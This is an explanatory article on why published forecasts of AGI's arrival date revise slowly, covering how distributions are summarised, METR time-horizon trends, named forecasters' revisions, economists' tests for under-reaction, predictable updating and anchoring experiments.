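# Why published forecasts of AGI's arrival date are slow to change

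## What a stated AGI date says and what makes it sticky

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Forecasters define it differently, sometimes very differently, so a date for AGI means little without its definition. Researchers, company heads and amateur forecasters have been publishing such dates for years, and a common complaint is that the dates are slow to change even as AI advances. Explanations range from the psychology of numbers to the way a website computes a median. Some people dispute that the dates are slow to change at all.

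### One number for a whole distribution

A forecast of AGI is, or ought to be, a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive, with some probability left for "much later" and "never". Publication usually reduces this distribution to one number, and there is more than one sensible way to do that.

Take an invented forecaster who holds these beliefs at the end of 2026:

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
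|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% |
| 2030 | 10% | 44% |
| 2031 | 8% | 52% |
| 2032 | 7% | 59% |
| 2033 | 6% | 65% |
| 2034 | 5% | 70% |
| 2035 | 5% | 75% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The forecaster's modal year, the single year they think AGI is most likely to arrive, is 2028. Their median date, by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, is late in 2031. Their 25% date is early in 2029 and their 75% date is the end of 2035. All four describe the same beliefs, and the forecaster could honestly publish any of them. The modal year is earlier than the median because AGI cannot arrive before now but can arrive almost any time after, and the long tail of late years makes the median later. The modal year is also the easiest of the four to misread, because this forecaster gives 2028 only a 14% chance and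 so thinks it about six times more likely that AGI will not arrive that year.

The choice of number also affects how much a forecaster seems to change their mind. Suppose this forecaster grows more doubtful and moves two percentage points from each year between 2029 and 2033 to the bottom row, ten points in total. The median slips by a year, to late 2032, and the 75% date slips by about ten years, to around 2045. The modal year is still 2028, so a reader who had seen only that number would think the forecaster had not changed their mind.

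Newspapers have overstated a change in a forecast by comparing different statistics. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that put the decisive events in 2027, the group's modal year. When the group released a new forecasting model some months later, the Guardian, the Independent and others reported a large delay. In the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland objects that the articles compared the old modal year with the output of the new model run at median settings, which is a different statistic from either the mode or the median. The articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a figure that came from Lifland's settings. Lifland concedes that the group had not displayed the old medians prominently.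 Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. That is a delay of about two and a half years, smaller than the one a reader gets by starting from 2027.

Older dates can be vaguer still. In 2018 Kokotajlo put a 30% chance on human-level AI by 2040, which the AI Futures Project's history converts to a median of "maybe" 2070. Where Kokotajlo named only a year, the history uses the middle of that year. These are fair ways to fill gaps in a record, but they mean that little can be concluded from a revision of a few months, or from the exact size of a revision that starts from a converted number.

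### Where the dates come from

Some dates come from individuals who publish forecasts under their own names, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Others come from organisations such as the research group AI Impacts, which asks many AI researchers much the same survey question every few years. The rest come from platforms such as Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one community figure and lets users change their forecasts at any time.

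Records of individual forecasts overrepresent people who revise their dates. In spring 2026, a writer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, charted people who had published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the same milestone. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* remarks in passing that most famous figures in AI give no specific date, and that those who do generally never update it. The chart therefore makes the field as a whole look quicker to change its forecasts than it is. It also can't show what people who never updated their dates now believe, because a 2023 date that someone never mentions again could be a firm conviction or an abandoned guess.

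### A sticky date and a sticky distance

People say "the forecast never changes" about two different patterns. A *sticky date* is a predicted year that stays the same despite evidence that should have changed it. For example, a forecaster says in 2016 that AGI will arrive in 2040 and still says 2040 in 2026, although AI has advanced much faster than they expected. A *sticky distance* is a predicted number of years until AGI that stays the same, so the predicted date keeps moving later. A forecaster who says "twenty years off" in 2006, 2016 and 2026 has moved the date from 2026 to 2036 to 2046.

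If forecast dates are plotted against the year of publication, a sticky date is a flat line, and a sticky distance is a line that rises one year for every year that passes. Either pattern can be reasonable. If events go as a forecaster predicted, the date should stay the same and the distance should shrink. A constant distance can make sense for a forecaster who thinks AGI depends on a breakthrough with the same small chance of happening each year. If that chance is 3.4%, the median forecast stays about twenty years away until the breakthrough happens.

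According to the AI Futures Project's history, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, while the time remaining until that date shrank from more than four years to about two and a half. Calling the forecast sticky would require showing that the evidence from those two years pointed to a different date, which the unchanged median alone cannot show.

### Who relies on the date

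A laboratory needs some estimate of when AGI will arrive to decide when its safeguards must be ready, a funder to judge whether a ten-year research programme will finish in time to be useful, and a legislature to judge whether a law can wait for the next session. Individuals make similar calculations. In February 2024, Kokotajlo explained that he expected to need some money within three years because he put the chance of AGI by about then at 50%.

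When a forecast date lags behind the evidence, it misleads the people who plan by it. If progress has sped up, they prepare too late. If it has slowed down, they spend money on emergencies that are not coming and wear out the patience of everyone they warned. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's numerical predictions in February 2026 and found that progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July, which still meant that anyone planning by the original scenario was somewhat early.

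Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He strongly criticizes plans that assume more time than that, and is equally critical of plans that fail if the crucial events take longer. Planning for both cases requires the forecaster's whole probability distribution, because a planner who has only the median cannot tell whether the forecaster gives AGI a 2% or a 20% chance of arriving next year.

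### The time horizon

Many forecasters who revised their dates in 2025 and 2026 cited the 50% *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

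A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable person new to the project two hours, not to how long the model works unattended. The model usually finishes much faster. METR warns that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a program can score. Most jobs are messier, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

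The reliability of an AGI date based on METR's time horizons depends on which part of the measure the forecaster uses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out that, judging by how difficult the tasks are for AI models, the climb from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the climb from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. So equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in ability.

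For a forecaster who extrapolates, the doubling time matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model's horizon is 16 hours and the forecaster expects some milestone at 2,000 hours, about a working year. Reaching it takes about seven doublings, which is 28 months at four months each and a little over four years at seven months each. Changing the starting horizon by a factor of 2.3 adds or removes only 1.2 doublings, or just under five months at the four-month pace.

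The forecasters' own accounts show this working in both directions. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the argument for very fast progress that year would have implied horizons of perhaps eight hours by then. Models were well short of that, although the doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, from about 210 historically. Kokotajlo, who said he broadly agreed with Greenblatt, gave a median around the end of 2029, later than the 2028 he had given in the spring. By April 2026 the measure supported earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", their name for AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because the estimated doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months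 to 4.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that forecasters tend to move their published dates by less than new evidence warrants. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and forecasts it himself, has the broadest evidence that expectations have lagged behind AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and not by much.

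This is good evidence that people expected too little, but weaker evidence that they *adjusted* too little, because a forecaster can start from a poor estimate and still revise it properly every month. For example, a METR researcher published predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence in mid-January. A month later, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, she judged the ones on software engineering much too conservative, so she corrected a large error quickly. The "again" in the title is more worrying, because someone who keeps missing in the same direction has probably not learned enough from the last miss.

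Weak evidence justifies only a small revision, so a forecast that changes little isn't necessarily sticky. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their dates "haven't changed much" and had become only slightly earlier. They had spent the months since their previous update improving their methods, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. A small change after that work seems to reflect care more than inertia. FutureSearch's chart also counts against the idea that dates barely move. Most of its forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

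Others think people now revise their forecasts too fast, and they disagree about an update that came three months after the quiet August one. METR had examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now thought it would likely arrive in 2027.

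Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions, but much of the movement seemed to him to be people "fixing their failure to update previously", since the laboratories had been describing their own acceleration for months. He also worried that some were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Ramez Naam, another technology writer, doubts the evidence itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, forecasters who ignored the chart were closer to the truth than those who followed it. His comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration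 had moved the AI Futures Project, and he complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report. Outsiders therefore can't see much of the evidence that prompted the November revision when they judge its size.

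## How far a date should move and how to test whether it moved too little

Judging whether a date moved too little requires knowing how far it should have moved, and forecasters rarely publish enough of their reasoning for an outsider to work that out. Probability theory gives part of the answer by determining how a date should change when a year passes without news. Economists have also used it to build tests that detect slow revision even when the tester doesn't know what evidence the forecaster had.

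### What an uneventful year does to a date

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2037. On average, they should expect to give the same figure next year for the same deadline. It may turn out higher or lower, but if they expected it to be higher on average, they would already have a reason to raise today's figure. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

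The median date is under no such rule. Let F(y) be the probability that the forecaster originally gave to AGI arriving by date y. If date t comes and AGI has not arrived, they must drop the probability they had placed on the dates now past, F(t), and scale up the remainder so that it adds to 100% again. The chance of arrival by some later date y becomes

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The new median, m, is the date at which this equals one half. Rearranging gives

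F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2.

A forecaster who spreads their probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2047 puts 5% on each year and has a median at the start of 2037. After one year without AGI, the original running total F(t) is 5%, so the new median is the point where that total reaches 52.5%. That is the middle of 2037, six months later than the old median.

If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster's probability of AGI by the start of 2037 falls from 50% to 47.4%. This drop is consistent with the martingale rule, which forbids predictable drift, because the forecaster had also allowed a 5% chance that AGI would arrive during 2027 and raise the probability to 100%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 50%. The drop can still look like predictable drift, because people reading forecasts in a world without AGI see only that outcome.

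If a forecaster gives AGI the same chance every year, their median date moves faster, receding by a full year per year because it always stays the same distance away. In general, a median recedes at a speed equal to the current probability per year divided by twice the probability per year around the median. The invented forecaster with an 8% chance for 2027 and a 14% chance for 2028 would therefore see their median slip by six or seven months, to spring 2032, if AGI doesn't arrive in 2027. It would then slip by slightly more than a year if AGI doesn't arrive in 2028 either, the year they had thought most likely.

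A forecaster who says 2037 and repeats it a year later has still updated their forecast. A year without AGI moves the median later, by half a year if the probability was evenly spread and by a full year if the yearly chance was constant, so something must have moved it earlier by the same amount. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 after two years, so something must have moved it earlier too, but nobody can say by how much without the full distribution behind the first forecast. This adjustment matters when a critic complains that a date failed to move by a year, but hardly matters when the evidence called for a move of ten years.

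### Partial adjustment

The simplest model of a sticky date is *partial adjustment*, in which the forecaster closes only a fraction k of the gap between their old date and the date that the evidence supports:

new date = old date + k × (date the evidence supports − old date).

Suppose a forecaster's date for AGI is 2050 when new evidence justifies moving it to 2030, but they close only 20% of the remaining gap each year. Ignoring the drift from years that pass without AGI, their date moves to 2046, then 2042.8, then 2040.2. If they make the first of those revisions in 2027, their published date in 2030 is still 2038.

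A move from 2050 to 2046 does not by itself show that a forecast is sticky. Evidence that points to 2030 at face value may be noisy, and a careful forecaster who combines it with good earlier reasons for 2050 may rightly end up at 2046. The careful forecaster then stays at 2046 until they learn something else, while the partial adjuster moves by a further 3.2 years and then 2.6 without any new information, each revision being 80% of the one before.

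### Does one revision predict the next?

The economist William Nordhaus devised a test for whether forecasts move too little. The analyst takes a series of forecasts of the same event, computes the change from each forecast to the next, and regresses each revision on the previous one. If the forecaster takes in news fully as it arrives, the coefficient is zero, because the previous revision already reflected everything known at the time. A positive coefficient means that the forecaster takes in news gradually, over several revisions. A negative coefficient means that the forecaster tends to overshoot and then reverse.

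Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments made between 1978 and 1982 and found that forecasters processed shocks slowly, which would fit a dislike of making large, rapid changes.

A much larger later study, *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014), used 188,639 individual forecasts of economic growth from 36 countries. It measured revisions over three months because some forecasters update only quarterly, and a shorter interval would have produced many revisions of zero. The coefficient was about 0.40 for the average forecast in each country, so when the average rose by one percentage point over three months, it typically rose by another 0.4 points over the next three.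 For individual forecasters, the coefficient was only about 0.20.

Anyone can run the Nordhaus test on AGI forecasts today because it doesn't require outcomes. It needs at least three forecasts of the same milestone from the same person, and preferably many more. But applying it directly to median dates can mislead. If an analyst pools forecasters whose medians recede at different speeds, those who delayed their date more in one revision will tend to delay it more in the next, and the drift from years without AGI will look like stickiness. It is safer to test the stated probability of AGI by a fixed year, corrected for the small fall that each year without AGI should cause. Few forecasters have published that probability often enough for this test.

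### Do errors follow revisions?

A second test checks whether forecast revisions predict the errors that remain after them. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress the forecast error (the eventual outcome minus the revised forecast) on the revision. If outcomes tend to be above the revised forecast after upward revisions, forecasters moved too little, and if outcomes tend to be below it, they moved too far.

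Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a coefficient of about 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation. For every point by which forecasters had raised the forecast, inflation came in about 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the revision had covered around 45% of the distance. In the partial-adjustment model the coefficient is (1 − k)/k, where k is the share of the distance that the revision covers. If a forecaster moves AGI's arrival from 2050 to 2046 and the true date is 2030, the revision is four years and the remaining error is sixteen, which gives a coefficient of 4.

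Nobody can run this test on AGI dates before AGI arrives. Even then it will be weak, because all the forecasters' errors will be about the same event, and they will give far less information than the same number of errors about separate events. For now, analysts can apply the test to predictions that come due every year, such as benchmark scores or time horizons, provided that the forecasters revised them at least once before the result came in. The findings would only partly carry over to AGI, because a person might revise benchmark forecasts promptly and still be slow to revise an AGI date.

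Some economists also criticize the test. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) found that the coefficients for individual inflation forecasters are unstable over time. They conclude that this instability can't be explained by the rational expectations hypothesis (REH), under which forecasters use all available information correctly, or by the leading models of biased forecasting. A single coefficient estimated over several decades may therefore average periods when a forecaster was slow to revise with periods when they were not.

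### Movement against uncertainty

Someone who learns should become more certain, and their beliefs should change along the way. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turn this idea into a test of stated probabilities in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

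In their example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the chance that both land heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16 either way. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

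People who underreact to news move their forecasts too little for the amount their uncertainty falls, and people who overreact move them too much. Movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty over any period, so an analyst can test AGI forecasts before the question resolves. But Augenblick and Rabin show that a single record of very small movements can never prove that someone is updating badly, since the person may have received no news worth moving for. They also advise using the test only on data whose total movement is at least 3. A forecaster who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10%, 20%, 35% and 40% in successive years would contribute a movement of 0.035 (the sum of the squared changes), so reaching 3 would take more than eighty such records.

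In the same invented record, the forecaster's uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.24, because 40% is closer to an even chance than 10% is. The fall in uncertainty is therefore −0.15, and movement exceeds it by 0.185. That points towards moving too much, even if the forecaster was updating too slowly all the way up. The test in effect measures whether beliefs drift back towards 50% more than they should. The Nordhaus test is better for a slow climb from a low starting point.

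This method cannot test a list of dates without probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any stream of reported expected values, however wildly it swings, would be likely under some process. Reporting the variance as well makes a test possible, because the expected movement in the expected value must equal the expected fall in variance. A published median has the same weakness as an expected value reported alone, which is another reason to want the forecaster's whole distribution.

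Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than three thousand people made of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% too much movement. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting personal trait. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal once the researchers removed changes that looked like trading noise.

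### Why a slow average need not mean slow individuals

Nearly all the older evidence that forecasts are slow to change came from averages, as the Dovern group pointed out in a VoxEU column, *How often do forecasters change their minds*. An average forecast can lag behind the evidence even when none of the individual forecasters do.

A hundred forecasters might all say 2045 when a new development justifies 2035. Each has different, unreliable evidence about the development. One reads a leaked result that seems to imply 2029, while another talks to an engineer whose account seems to imply 2041. Knowing that their own evidence is unreliable, each sensibly gives it half weight and keeps half weight on 2045. The errors cancel out across the group, so the average forecast moves to 2040. Each forecaster responded correctly to the evidence they had, but the average moved only half as far as the combined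 evidence justified because nobody saw all of it.

If every forecaster instead reacts 50% more strongly than they should, the average moves to 2037.5. That is still short of 2035, even though every individual overreacted. Forecasters who saw extreme evidence will have moved their dates much too far and will have to move them back.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this combination in real forecasts. They ran the error-on-revision test on 22 series of economic and financial forecasts from two long-running US surveys, each with about forty forecasters at a time, first on the average forecast and then on the individuals. The coefficient for the average was positive, meaning too little movement, in 17 of the 22. The coefficient for individuals was negative, meaning too much, in 14. Five of the series show the range:

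| Forecast of | Average forecast | Individual forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.02 | −0.19 |

Unemployment and short-term interest rates are exceptions, where individual forecasters were slow too. To explain the rest, Bordalo and colleagues propose that each forecaster gives too much weight to outcomes that their latest news has made more likely, and they estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should. They also concluded that errors in the data and forecasters' incentives were both unlikely to explain the pattern.

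Bordalo and colleagues' result does not fully agree with the Dovern study, where individual forecasters of growth also showed some smoothing, though only half as much as the averages. Growth is a borderline case in both studies. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, the individual coefficient for real GDP was slightly negative in one survey and slightly positive in the other. Both studies found a gap between the average forecast and the individual forecasts, and in the Dovern data the average was slower to change in 29 of 31 countries.

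An average forecast will also lag if people update fully but at different times. The Dovern group tested this explanation and found little support for it among professionals. Between 80% and 90% of their forecasters had revised at least once in any three months, but if staggered updates explained the slow averages, forecasters would have revised only about every six months. Most AGI forecasters aren't paid to submit a number every month, and many well-known figures never revise a published date, so stale individual forecasts probably slow an average of AGI dates more than they slow an average of GDP forecasts.

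Whether forecasters move too much or too little may also depend on the strength of the news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters do the same, they will move their dates too much after an ordinary model release and too little when the trend itself changes. These errors could offset each other, so a coefficient estimated over all their revisions together could come out near zero.

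### Predictable updating

The application of these ideas closest to AGI forecasting concerns risk rather than dates. Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, noticed that each new AI model made many people more worried about catastrophe, even people who had fully expected a better model. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that if you can foresee that a coming event will leave you more worried on balance, you should be more worried now.

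People often get this argument wrong. The direction of a revision can be predictable, but the average revision, weighted by probability, must be zero. In Carlsmith's example, you think GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, is 80% likely to be frighteningly capable. You would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so your estimate today should be 42%. You can be 80% confident that this estimate will soon rise, because an 80% chance of an eight-point rise is balanced by a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

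It is a mistake to answer 10% today because the model is still far away and abstract, and then say 50% on meeting it. Forecasters can make the same mistake with dates. A forecaster might think current trends have a 70% chance of holding through next year, and give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance if they hold and a 10% chance if they break. That forecaster should already say 31%. If they say 15% and wait, readers will later see a sharp revision in response to news, and will not know that the forecaster had expected most of it.

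Carlsmith's 2021 report gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with one, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

Carlsmith also says that a probability should never have more than a 1/x chance of growing x-fold. If you give AGI by 2030 a 5% chance, you should think it at most 25% likely that you will ever reach 20%, because otherwise the average of your future beliefs would be above 5%. The limit is strictest for sceptics with very small probabilities, who must be almost certain that nothing will ever persuade them.

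Even so, some steady drift can be reasonable. Suppose you are in a boat heading down a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you. A mile ahead, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. Your chance of dying is 8% now, and it will probably rise to 10%, because you expect to see no sign. Carlsmith thinks some moderate views of AI work the same way, and that people who hold them should expect to grow more worried before they feel relief. But the rise is only two points. If your estimate jumped to 50% when you passed the place where the sign should have been, the missing sign alone would not explain it.

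One reader replied to the essay with the example of a 1% chance of disaster every year until 2050 and none after that. Each safe year lowers the total risk, much as each year without AGI lowers the probability in an AGI forecast. Another reader considered a person whose estimate swings between 20% and 30%. That person should have given each rise a probability of at most two thirds and each fall at most seven eighths, which makes ten full swings less than half a percent likely. This counts against a forecaster whose figure rises with every product launch and falls again the month after.

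According to a reply that draws on macroeconomics, a run of revisions in one direction can be rational when the thing being forecast contains a slow-moving trend, as economists have argued about financial markets' repeated revisions to their interest-rate forecasts. A forecaster who starts out thinking a steep trend unlikely, and then lives through one, will keep revising the same way while learning that the trend is real. Under the martingale rule, revisions balance out across all the futures the forecaster thought possible, but the forecaster lives through only one of them. This weakens any test of AGI forecasts, because even hundreds of forecasters have shared one history. A strong correlation between their successive revisions might show only that AI progress surprised them all in the same direction.

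Carlsmith suggested that people who had watched the steady gains from training larger models had the information they needed before ChatGPT, but not everything was foreseeable. A commenter recalled an argument from about 2018 to 2021 that either AGI would come before 2025 or progress would stall. It rested on OpenAI's estimate that the computing power used for training was doubling every 3.4 months, a rate at which a single training run would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025. The real doubling time turned out to be six to ten months, and the returns to computing power were better than the early estimates had implied. Some of the forecasters who moved their dates earlier in 2023 were therefore responding to facts that were misstated in the public record of 2020.

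Carlsmith warns against using any of this as a reason to update slowly. A person who once said one in a thousand and now finds 20% convincing might reason that a good forecaster would almost never make such a leap, and so lower the new figure. But the old number may just have been a bad one, not based on a careful distribution, in which case the person should admit the error and move the whole way. The Nordhaus test would not flag this as moving too little, because someone who goes from 2050 to 2030 in one step, and then stays there until there is fresh news, leaves no series of smaller revisions in the same direction.

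## Anchoring on an earlier figure and on round years

Anchoring has the most research behind it of the psychological explanations for why forecasters adjust their dates only partially. A number already in someone's mind pulls their later estimates towards it. A forecaster who said 2045 three years ago probably remembers that date when they return to the question. No published experiment seems to have tested this on AGI dates, so the evidence comes from experiments with other quantities and from professional forecasts of the economy.

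### The experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, had participants watch a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

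People also anchor on numbers they work out for themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median guess was 2,250. Another group saw the same product written from 1 up to 8, and their median guess was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards from there, but not nearly far enough.

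Anchoring has held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many well-known findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated experiments on 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. In the anchoring experiments, people saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low before estimating the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest, the distance from San Francisco to New York or the number of babies born each day in the United States. The two groups' estimates differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question, and the difference was statistically significant in every sample on every question. The original study had reported 0.93, though it measured the effect differently.

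People can't look up the date of AGI as they can the height of Everest. Of the questions used in laboratory studies of anchoring, the most similar may be how likely a nuclear war is, since that event also has no track record. *What have I just done?*, a later paper on anchoring, cites work by Plous (1989) showing that anchors affect people's answers to that question.

A forecaster's old AGI date summarises what they knew when they chose it, so some pull towards it is right. In the experiments, people were pulled towards a number from a wheel of fortune, which gave them no useful information. This makes it likely that forecasters stay too close to their old dates, but the experiments can't show how much of the pull is excessive.

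The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich ran the experiments most like a forecaster's situation, in which people come up with their own starting points. To work out when George Washington became president, for example, people may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move forward because they know he took office later. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2001), people who described their reasoning mentioned adjusting only when the starting point was their own. People also ended up closer to their own starting point when the researchers had them nod while considering possible answers than when they shook their heads. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (Epley and Gilovich, 2004), the adjustments fell short of the true answers, and people who started from different numbers ended up with different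 estimates.

Like the people who start from 1776, a forecaster revising a date starts from a number of their own and often thinks they know which way to move. But those people are certain that 1776 is wrong, while a forecaster may think their old date is still right. The forecaster may also have made the old date public and be embarrassed to change it, which none of these experiments measured.

### Why people stop short

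In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich tested their explanation of anchoring, that people adjust from a starting point only until they reach a plausible value. Suppose two forecasters agree that the evidence is compatible with any date from 2031 to 2041. If one previously said 2050 and the other 2027, the first would move to 2041 and the second to 2031, leaving them ten years apart. If this explanation is right, forecasters revise their dates less when uncertainty is wide, because they reach the edge of the plausible range sooner. AGI forecasts, which are very uncertain, would be especially prone to anchoring.

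Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that selective recall causes anchoring. When people consider whether a number is right, they think of facts that fit it and then base their estimate on those facts. A forecaster who asks whether 2045 is still right will remember the obstacles that made them choose 2045 more easily than recent reasons to expect AGI sooner. If they are right, a forecaster who wrote fifty pages defending a date would be more firmly anchored than one who only named a year, because the first has more supporting reasons to remember.

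These explanations seemed to imply different effects of effort. People who stop adjusting too early should adjust further if they try harder, but trying harder may not help people who are remembering the wrong facts. Researchers had found that paying people for accuracy moved them further from starting points they had come up with themselves, but not from numbers that an experimenter supplied. Many concluded that each explanation was right for one kind of anchor.

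Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, argue that the effect of motivating people to be accurate depends on whether they know which way to adjust from an anchor. In their example, someone who has seen the figure 500,000 guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. If then offered money for accuracy, that person may worry that they have already gone too far and move back towards 500,000. In the experiments, motivation moved people further from the anchor when they were sure of the direction but not when they were unsure, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or been given it.

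Forecasters of AGI are often unsure whether to move their date earlier or later. In August 2025, for example, the best models' time horizons were well short of what the fastest forecasts had implied, but were doubling faster than before. Simmons and colleagues' results suggest that when forecasters are unsure in this way, thinking harder won't necessarily take them further from the old date.

More recent work counts against both explanations. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if people adjust step by step and stop too early, hurrying them should leave them closer to the anchor. In one of their four experiments, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint such as "longer than" half the true length or "shorter than" twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after a high anchor than after a low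 one, so the anchors worked. People with a two-minute limit finished in about half the time the others took, but they were not significantly more anchored. Across all four experiments, with 898 people, time pressure made almost no difference. Röseler and colleagues concluded that the current version of the stopping-too-early model is wrong, and they consider the selective-recall model falsified by earlier work. They suspect that people move back and forth instead of steadily away from the anchor.

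*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people also anchor because they dislike making adjustments that seem extreme. A forecaster who had published a date of 2050 might accept that the evidence points to 2030 but be reluctant to move the date by twenty years at once. They would then move it by five years, and by another five at the next update, which is the pattern that the Nordhaus test detects. This is an extrapolation, since the research was not about AGI dates or repeated revisions.

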